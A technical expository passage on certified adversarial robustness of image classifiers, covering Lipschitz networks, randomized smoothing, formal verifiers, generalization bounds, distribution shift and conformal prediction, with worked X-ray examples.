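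Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid upper bound on the constant of the whole network. If one layer can magnify a change in its input by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together can magnify it by at most 6. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and its ℓ2 constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU never magnifies a change, so its constant is 1.

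This limit is usually far too high, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. For example, one layer might double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and the next layer might do the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Even with only two layers, a certified radius based on the product would be a quarter of the correct size.

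A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the network's constant is known and small. Brau and colleagues give the example of ResNet-56, an ordinary network whose margin on one photograph falls from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

The usual remedy is to make every matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. Every linear layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does any chain of them. Constants below 1 would also give a valid certificate, but they would shrink the signal and the margin with it. For example, 32 layers that each scale their input by 0.9 leave about 3% of the original signal.

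Ordinary training would destroy orthogonality at the first step, because a small change to an orthogonal matrix generally makes it non-orthogonal. Some methods add a penalty to the loss, which pulls each matrix back towards orthogonality but may not make it exactly orthogonal. Others write the matrix as a formula that gives an orthogonal matrix for every setting of its parameters. In two dimensions, the formula could be a rotation by an angle θ, which remains a rotation however training changes θ. Other methods change the training algorithm so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

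Once the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, the certified radius can be computed from the margin alone, which is the gap between the top two scores. If an X-ray scores 2.0 for pneumonia and 1.4 for normal, the margin is 0.6 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. The √2 appears because a change of length r in the list of scores can lower the top score by r/√2 and raise the second-highest by the same amount, which narrows the margin by √2 × r. Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network, the same as an ordinary prediction.

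Training still has to produce margins large enough to be useful. The GloRo method adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 × L times the developers' target radius. For the X-ray above and a target radius of 0.3, the extra class scores 1.4 + 0.42 = 1.82. This is less than 2.0, so the X-ray is certified. For a target of 0.5, the extra class scores 2.11, so the X-ray is not certified. Training the network to score the correct class above the extra class encourages both accuracy and a large radius.

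### LipNeXt, and the problem with attention

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) extended this approach to networks with two billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Many earlier Lipschitz networks relied on convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image, and keeping convolutions orthogonal takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse the sign of its values.

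LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some of its channels by one position up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Instead of applying ReLU, which erases negative values, it takes the absolute value of some channels, which loses less of the signal. Each training step is small enough that a short approximate formula keeps the matrices almost orthogonal. Once per pass through the training data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

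On ImageNet, the version trained for small perturbations classified 57.0% of images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 41.2% at ε = 36/255. The version trained for larger perturbations classified 41.0% correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 22.4% at ε = 1, a big advance over the 14.2% certified by the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. The gain at the smaller radius is modest, since BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and was trained with additional computer-generated images, had already reached 40.7%.

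Both radii are small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly, moves each value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, and a change of 1 moves it by about two thirds of a step. Gabriel and Yusuf's weaker attack has an ℓ2 size of about 4.7 on a greyscale image, which is far outside both radii.

Making the network wider helped more than making it deeper. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at ε = 1, a 32-layer network certified 22.9% of images at the smallest width tested and 30.0% at four times that width. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised the figure only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

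This approach does not suit transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. The weights are computed from products of pairs of items, so both the values being averaged and their weights depend on the input.

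For example, suppose three items have values t, a and −a, and the first item gives each item a weight proportional to e^(tv), where v is that item's value. When t is 0, the weights are equal and the weighted average is 0. A slight increase in t moves weight from −a to a, and the average rises (1 + 2a²)/3 times as fast as t. This factor is 67 when a is 10 and 6,667 when a is 100, and it grows without limit as a increases. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, the factor has a finite upper limit, but that limit can be very large.

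Researchers have designed substitutes for dot-product attention that have a finite Lipschitz constant, for example by computing the attention weights from distances instead of dot products. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network. It turns the original classifier f into a new classifier g, which outputs the class that f would choose most often if the image carried random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The certificate applies to g and not to f. Since nobody can compute g exactly, the program estimates it:

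1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the candidate class.
4. If p is above 1/2, output the candidate with the certified ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645.

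For the third step, the standard choice is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, as Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) describe in *RRISE*. This bound is the probability p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a chance of only α. Any smaller p would make such a count even less likely. If 970 of 1,000 noisy copies of an X-ray are classified as pneumonia and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.5 × 1.645 = 0.82. Using 100,000 copies, with the same share classified as pneumonia, would raise the radius only to 0.93.

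The radius formula is itself a Lipschitz bound. Averaging over the noise makes the probability of the candidate class change gradually as the image changes, even if f is erratic. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of this probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. In the example, this transformed value starts at 1.645 or higher and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. The candidate keeps its majority while the value is above zero, and the value can't reach zero before a distance of 1.645/2 ≈ 0.82.

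The radius is limited even when all n copies get the same vote. The lower bound on the winning class's probability is then α^(1/n), because a class with that probability would win every vote with a chance of exactly α. For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, the largest any image can get at these settings. With 1,000 votes the maximum radius is 2.46σ, and raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million votes. A larger σ also raises the maximum, but the extra noise makes the images harder to classify.

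With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering α, the chance of a false certificate, from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that smoothing can certify from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. This is a loss of less than 5%, with no additional samples. Hu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance requires many more samples.

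Speed is a more serious problem. Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on one graphics card. Park and colleagues calculate that all 50,000 test images would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. According to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations have therefore used at most 1,000 images, which leaves a statistical uncertainty of about three percentage points in the reported accuracy.

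Park and colleagues avoid most of the voting at the time of use. They hold the votes in advance on training images, then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result from the clean image in a single pass. The surrogate can be overconfident, so they compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of calibration images and calculate a deduction δ that covers the overestimate for nearly all of those images. If the surrogate predicts a share of 0.97 and δ is 0.02, the radius is again calculated from 0.95 and is 0.82. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from the full vote, and the computation saved made up for the preparation after about 100,000 images.

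The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because its deduction is valid only for new images drawn at random from the same population as the calibration images. An image designed by an attacker does not meet this condition. The attacker could try to fool the surrogate, which is an ordinary network, into predicting a large majority for the wrong class. A full vote is valid even on an image chosen by an attacker, because it relies only on random noise that the program adds.

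Smoothing is more accurate than Lipschitz networks at large radii. At ε = 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of their test images in 2019, while LipNeXt certified 22.4% in 2026. Later smoothing methods improved the results by using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, to clean up the noisy copies before classifying them.

### Verifying a finished network

A verifier takes the network as it is and tries to calculate how low the margin can go inside the ball. The simplest method pushes intervals through the layers. Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

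h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

Both inputs are 0, which gives a margin of 2.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 1. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so after ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. If both could be 2 at once, the margin would be −1.5, so the interval method can't prove that the prediction is stable.

The two neurons can't both reach 2, because the first reaches 2 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the second is then 0. The smallest possible margin is 0.5, so the prediction is stable. Intervals can't show this because they are computed for each neuron separately, even when neurons share inputs.

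Linear relaxation keeps some of that connection by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. Between −2 and 2, the function max(0, z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1, which joins its two end points. Therefore

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel. Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum is at most 3, and the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is much closer to the true minimum, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness.

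More generally, if a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, and a verifier can tune this slope to get the best bound. If the interval does not cross zero, ReLU is linear on it and needs no approximation. In a deep network, the verifier carries these lines through each layer, a method called linear bound propagation.

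Branch-and-bound finishes the proof by splitting it into cases. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the relaxed bound on h₁ + h₂ is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or positive, then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5 in every case, which proves that the prediction is stable. For an unstable prediction, the search would eventually find a counterexample, an input with a negative margin.

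Each neuron whose interval crosses zero can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, and although good bounds settle most of them early, some problems remain too hard to solve. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. The verification tool that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe in *NNV3* switches to sampling when exact analysis becomes intractable, and its guarantee is then only probabilistic.

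### What verifiers can do in practice

An annual competition tests verifiers on a common set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

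The same tool won again the next year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. The main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24, so comparing the two years' totals does not measure progress.

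SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, is a baseline for judging how much the more elaborate methods add. It first attacks the network, then tries linear bounds without any branching. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%.

The winner's 94% covers networks of very different sizes, so it doesn't show how often a verifier can settle a question about a modern image classifier. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the winner solved all of them. It solved 80% of the problems for two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, trained on small photographs in 100 categories. The winner's own developers had proposed these image problems and, to make the set harder, had left out images that a quick bound could certify.

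The largest network in the main track has 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties set for that network, but these ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. Verifiers can also handle attention, because they need bounds only for inputs within the ball, but the two vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters each.

Verification works better if developers train the network for it, for example by including interval bounds in the training loss. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds to verify each image. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified robust accuracy of 66.04%. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified robust accuracy of 35.49%.

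At 2/255, a wider network was more accurate on unaltered images (85.37%), but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network, so the wider network could still be the more robust of the two if most of its unresolved predictions are stable. The verifier had already run for roughly 400 hours on those unresolved images, adding together the time for each image, and settling the question would take longer.

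### Comparing the three routes

| Route | Strength of proof | Largest network | Work per image | Example of certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded network | always holds | 2 billion parameters | one pass | 22.4% on ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1 (Hu and colleagues) |
| Randomized smoothing | holds with a chosen confidence, often 99.9% | no fixed limit | up to 100,000 passes | 37% on ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1 (Cohen and colleagues) |
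| Verifier | always holds, and can also refute | 138 million parameters, usually far fewer | up to 1,000 seconds, sometimes without an answer | 66.0% on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 (Ladner and colleagues) |

"Always holds" assumes the certifying software has no errors. The speeds suit different uses. A hospital could wait two minutes for 100,000 votes on an X-ray, but a car approaching a junction needs an answer in a fraction of a second, which favours a Lipschitz-bounded network.

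The accuracies in the table are hard to compare because they refer to different norms and different images. For CIFAR-10, the norms can be roughly converted. Each image has 3,072 brightness values, so the ℓ2 size of a change is at most √3,072, or about 55, times its ℓ∞ size. An ℓ2 certificate with radius 108/255 therefore covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95/255. The best LipNeXt network certified 55.8% of images at this ℓ2 radius, while the network trained for verification certified 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The verifier therefore gave the better guarantee for small changes to every pixel, even though LipNeXt was trained on extra data and classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly.

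### The price in accuracy

Certified networks also make more mistakes on images that nobody has attacked. Ordinary networks have exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet for years, while the more accurate LipNeXt network reaches 57.0% and its counterpart for ε = 1 reaches 41.0%. A hospital would have to show that the perturbations covered by the certificate are likely enough to justify this large loss of accuracy.

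Even at a fixed radius, developers can choose different compromises between certifying more images and classifying more unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, an earlier Lipschitz network called AOL certified 49.0% of images at ε = 108/255, compared with 43.3% for a LipNeXt network trained without extra data. But AOL classified 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with LipNeXt's 85.0%.

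Requiring a proof also lowers accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that classifies 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest available attacks but has no certificate. At 8/255, the usual radius for such tests, the network trained for verification has a certified accuracy of only 35.49%. Part of the gap may be real fragility that the attacks missed, and part is the accuracy that developers give up to make a network provable.

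Smoothing reduces accuracy because the underlying classifier has to recognise noisy images. Running a verifier on a trained network does not reduce its accuracy, but an ordinary network may have few stable predictions to verify, as the rapid collapse of ResNet-56's margin suggests.

### The effect of more training data

More data recovers part of the loss. Hu and colleagues trained the same 256-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 with and without additional images from a diffusion model:

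| | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| With generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |

The gain is largest at the larger radius. On ImageNet, generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%.

Larger networks need the extra generated images. Without them, quadrupling LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of the training images that don't apply to new ones. With generated images, doubling the network's size again raised certified accuracy slightly, from 54.9% to 55.8%.

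Adding training data increases certified robust accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. At that rate, a gain of 20% would require sixteen times as many images. Developers can often find or generate that many everyday photographs, but labelled scans of a rare disease are much harder to obtain.

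## How far does a result on test cases carry over to new cases and changed conditions?

LipNeXt's certified robust accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet is the share of test images for which its prediction was both correct and certified robust. A hospital can apply such a figure to next year's patients only by assuming something about how the new cases relate to the test cases.

### What a held-out test set can prove

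A held-out test set is a collection of cases that played no part in training. Call a case a failure if the classifier gets it wrong or can't certify it at the chosen radius, and let q be the failure rate in the whole population. If the n test cases are an independent random draw from that population, the chance of exactly k failures is

(n choose k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k).

The exact binomial interval follows from this formula. Its upper end is the failure rate q at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the chance of k or more failures is 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate with at least 95% confidence. The ten invented X-rays in the first section had five failures at radius 0.5, which gives an interval from 19% to 81%. With 50 failures in 1,000 cases, the interval runs from 3.7% to 6.5%.

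Hoeffding's bound is a simpler formula. With probability at least 1 − δ,

q ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 50 failures in 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound gives an upper limit of 8.9%, while the exact one-sided limit is 6.3%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it allows for the larger random variation of an event that happens half the time. But it also works for the average of any loss between 0 and 1, and it can be used to calculate in advance how many cases a test needs. Getting within one percentage point of the true rate requires about 15,000 cases.

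The exact limit is simple to calculate when a test produces no failures. If the failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). This bound falls to 5% when qn = ln 20, or about 3, so zero failures in n cases limits the failure rate to about 3/n at 95% confidence. Three hundred cases without a failure support a claim of "below 1%". A claim of "below one in a million" needs about three million cases, or 4.7 million if one of them fails. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would need 41 years to collect three million, and a radiologist would have to establish the true diagnosis for each.

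At the usual setting of α, up to one smoothing certificate in a thousand may also be false, so no number of test cases can establish an error rate of one in a million. The developers would first have to set α well below one in a million, which, as the previous section showed, reduces the certified radius only slightly.

Test cases can easily fail to be independent. A hundred video frames of the same stop sign are closer to one case than to a hundred, and repeated X-rays of the same patient have the same problem. Reusing a test set also weakens the result. If a team tries 20 classifiers on the same cases and reports one that had no failures, it has to divide the 5% error allowance by 20, which doubles the upper limit on the failure rate to about 6/n. The limit applies only to the network tested, because retraining can produce one that behaves differently.

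### Bounds from the training images

Developers can't apply the binomial interval to their training images, because they trained the network to do well on those images. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network with about 96% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on the test images. A binomial interval based on the 50,000 training images would have put the network's accuracy under attack on new images within 0.2 percentage points of 96%.

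A valid bound has to allow for the choice. For a loss between 0 and 1, Yin and colleagues give one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier in the class at once:

robust risk ≤ robust risk on the training images + 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The last term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, it is only 1.8 percentage points. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit noise. Computing it involves giving each training image a random sign, +1 or −1, and finding the classifier in the class whose worst-case losses best match the signs. R is the average quality of that match. If the class can match every pattern of signs, R is ½ and the bound is at least 100%, which makes it uninformative.

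The perturbation enters the bound through R. As shown earlier, changing each pixel by up to ε can lower the margin of a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If training only limits the Euclidean length of the weights to W, that sum can reach W√d for an image with d pixels. Yin and colleagues prove that the perturbation can increase the complexity of the scores by as much as εW√d/√n, and that some dependence on √d is unavoidable. With 500 X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, ε = 0.021 and W = 1, the increase is 0.21. If training instead limits the sum of the absolute weights to 1, the √d factor disappears and the increase is 0.0009.

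Yin and colleagues found the same √d in a lower bound for neural networks, whereas without an attacker the complexity grows only with the logarithm of d. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the linear analysis to every ℓp norm and identifies when the extra dependence on d appears. It does not appear, for instance, if the perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε and the weights have Euclidean length at most W, because the perturbation then lowers the margin by at most εW.

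### Whether the numbers are useful for deep networks

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, derived a generalization bound for deep networks under ℓ2 perturbations that is only slightly larger than the ordinary bound. If no training image has a Euclidean length above B, the ordinary bound is proportional to B and the robust one to B + ε, where ε is the maximum size of the perturbation. They conclude that the perturbation term can't explain why robust accuracy drops so much between training and test images. They think a more likely reason is that adversarial training produces larger weights, since both bounds grow with the product of the layers' norms.

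That product also makes the bounds very large. For the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the bound on the gap between training and test error exceeded one billion, although no error rate can exceed 1. They call finding smaller bounds of this kind an open problem, with or without an attacker. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, derives a similar link between a network's Lipschitz constant and its error on new cases. Such results suggest which quantities training should keep small, even if they give no usable error rate.

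The PAC-Bayes method does better by bounding the average error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from around the trained ones. The bound is small if training has not moved that distribution far from one fixed in advance. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, obtained bounds below 100% for networks on CIFAR-10, but for generalization without an attacker. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports meaningful bounds for attacked images, but they average over the perturbations, so they don't cover the worst one. A hospital that needs an error figure for one particular network can get a far better one by testing it on 1,000 labelled X-rays set aside for that purpose.

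### Whether robustness takes more data

Earlier bounds on the number of training cases needed for robust learning could grow exponentially with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the growth to linear for classes that contain a perfectly robust classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, then proved that robust learning needs the same number of cases as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, for every perturbation set and whether or not the class contains such a classifier.

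Both methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. A single robustly trained classifier can fail however much data it gets, because an attacker needs only one weak spot near each new image. Suppose 100 classifiers each have a weak spot near an X-ray, all in different places. No single image fools more than one classifier, so the vote is right for every image in the ball around the X-ray.

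In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out one training case at a time and check whether the vote of classifiers trained on the rest is robust on that case. If the class contains a classifier that is right on every perturbed training case, the number of left-out cases on which the vote fails is at most 60 times the VC dimension of the class. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 cases, that is at most 600 failures, or 0.6%.

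This does not yet help with large networks because, as Yin and colleagues note, the VC dimension usually grows with the number of parameters. If a network with 256 million parameters has a VC dimension of that order, the limit of 60 times the dimension is far above the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Montasser also proved that the vote can need up to 2^(v+1) − 1 training runs for a class of VC dimension v, and that in the worst case extra data cannot replace these runs.

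The results compare the hardest cases of robust and ordinary learning, so an easy problem can still require more examples when the classifier must be robust. Yin and colleagues cite the problem of separating two round clouds of points in d dimensions. Without an attacker, a fixed number of examples is enough, but a robust classifier needs a number proportional to √d.

### An excess-risk bound and its price

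None of these bounds allows for the possibility that even the best network in the class fits the truth badly. Liu and colleagues include this in their bound on adversarial excess risk, the gap between a trained network's risk under attack and the lowest achievable. They assume that:

- every input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and stays in that range when perturbed;
- the loss has a finite slope with respect to the score;
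- the best score function is smooth to degree α, which is at least 1 and roughly counts how many times one can differentiate it;
- training finds the exact minimum of the worst-case loss, over networks whose size and Lipschitz constant grow with n at prescribed rates.

Then, apart from constants and logarithms, the Liu and colleagues bound is

adversarial excess risk ≤ n^(−α/(2d + 3α)) + ε × n^(−(d + 3α − 1)/(2d + 3α)).

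The limit on the Lipschitz constant has to balance two errors. A low limit prevents the networks from fitting the best function, while a high limit requires larger networks, which need more data.

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first shrinks more slowly the more measurements or pixels each case has. With ten measurements per patient and α = 1, the exponent is −1/23, so halving the term takes 2²³, or about eight million, times as many patients. With a 224 by 224 X-ray, the exponent is about −1/100,000, and the number of patients must grow by a factor with some 30,000 digits. Real networks learn from far fewer images. The assumptions leave out whatever makes real X-rays easier to learn than an arbitrary smooth function of 50,176 variables, so the bound can't give a number for them.

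### When the population changes

Everything so far assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Suppose a hospital lends its classifier to a second hospital that has a different scanner. Pair each patient of the first hospital with a patient of the second who has the same diagnosis. By the Lipschitz bound for a single input, the loss on the second image exceeds the loss on the first by at most L times the distance between the images. Averaging over all pairs gives

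risk at the second hospital ≤ risk at the first + L × average distance between paired images.

This holds for every such pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance between the two populations, computed only over pairings in which each case keeps its diagnosis. If L is 2 and the distance is 0.05, the risk can rise by at most 0.10.

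Suppose each patient at one hospital is paired with a patient at another. If 5% of patients have pneumonia at the first hospital and 8% at the second, at least 3% of the pairs must have different diagnoses. In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) account for this by including a change of label in the distance. For a loss between 0 and 1, each mismatched pair can add as much as 1 to the loss, so the bound rises by at least 0.03.

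Gokavarapu and colleagues state a version of the bound that measures only the distance between the images. They assume that patients with identical images have the same chance of disease at both hospitals, but this isn't enough, because the proof doesn't account for diagnoses that change abruptly between two similar images. Suppose all the patients at the first hospital are healthy, all those at the second are sick, and their images differ by only 0.01. A classifier that always outputs "normal" has L = 0, so the bound allows no increase in error, yet the classifier's error rate rises from 0% to 100%.

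Certificates give a similar bound without a Lipschitz constant. If a prediction at the first hospital is correct and certified at radius r, it stays correct for the paired image from the second hospital when that image lies within r. If the average distance between paired images is W, at most a share W/r of the pairs can be farther apart than r. Accuracy at the second hospital is therefore at least the certified robust accuracy at the first, minus W/r. For example, if 60% of predictions at the first hospital are correct and certified at radius 0.5, and the average distance is 0.05, at least 50% of predictions at the second are correct.

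### Training against the worst nearby population

Wasserstein robust optimization trains a classifier for the worst population within an average distance ρ of the training data. This is a stricter test than a norm ball of the same size. Tu and colleagues point out that an attacker who moves every image by at most ε moves the whole population by at most ε, so the risk under attack can't exceed the worst risk over nearby populations. The population risk can be higher because a limit on the average allows a few images to move a long way if most stay unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove that, for continuous losses and scores, the two risks are equal if the limit applies to each case separately and every case keeps its label.

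Searching through all nearby populations is impossible, but the problem has an equivalent dual form, which Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, use as their starting point:

worst risk = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [λρ + average over cases of max over x′ of (loss at x′ − λ‖x′ − x‖)].

The number λ sets the penalty per unit of distance. For each image, the attacker looks for the change that gives the highest loss after subtracting the total penalty.

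Suppose four correctly classified images lie at distances 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 2 from their nearest misclassified neighbours. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the images can move by an average distance of at most ρ = 0.15. With a penalty of λ = 2 per unit of distance, flipping the first image gains 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 and flipping the second gains 0.2, while flipping either of the others gives a net loss. Leaving those two in place makes the average gain 0.2, and adding λρ = 0.3 gives an upper limit of 0.5 on the worst-case risk. Every nonnegative λ gives a valid upper limit, and this one is exact because moving the first two images uses a total distance of 0.6, an average of 0.15, and makes half the predictions wrong. If each image could move only within a norm ball of radius 0.15, none of the four predictions would change.

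The inner maximum is still too hard to compute exactly for a deep network. Kwon and colleagues replace the whole expression with the average loss plus ρ times a norm of its gradients, which is the gradient penalty again. They prove that the approximation error shrinks faster than ρ if the gradient changes gradually, the inputs are bounded and the gradient isn't zero almost everywhere. Their theorem uses Wasserstein distances that weight long moves more heavily than a plain average does.

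### Why the distance is rarely known

Anyone using these bounds must supply the distance to the new population. Gokavarapu and colleagues say that this distance must either be a design choice or come from data with a stated confidence. If it is a design choice, the guarantee is that the risk stays below a limit as long as the next hospital's population is within the chosen distance ρ. Nobody can check that condition before the hospital supplies images. A car maker has the same problem with next winter's roads, which it can't photograph in advance.

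The distance is hard to estimate even with sample images. X-rays have so many pixels that two random samples from the same hospital contain few close matches, so the measured distance between them is large even though the true distance is zero. Unlabelled images also aren't enough to determine whether the relation between image and diagnosis has changed.

Ordinary differences between scanners can also be large on this scale. If the second scanner makes every pixel 2.1% brighter, each 224 by 224 image moves by about 4.7 in ℓ2. With L = 1, the bound allows the risk to rise by 4.7, even though the loss can never exceed 1. The classifier may still handle the brighter images well, but the bound can't be used to show that it does.

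### Answer sets with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about correctness without bounding the network at all. Its output is a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. A hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Collect n labelled X-rays that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the true diagnosis, so that a high score means a poor prediction.
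3. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, output every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. It therefore falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. With 99 X-rays, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a patient with probabilities of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.25 for normal and 0.05 for COVID-19, the output is "pneumonia or normal".

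An attacker can break this guarantee by lowering the probability of the true diagnosis. We can restore it by finding an upper bound M on how far any perturbation in the ball can raise the score, and adding M to the threshold. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1.2 and ε is 0.1, M is 0.12 and the threshold becomes 0.97. The set then contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, even under attack, but for this patient it contains all three diagnoses and is useless. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) describes the same weakness in a method that obtains M from randomized smoothing. That method's threshold rises in proportion to the radius, and its answer sets are often too large.

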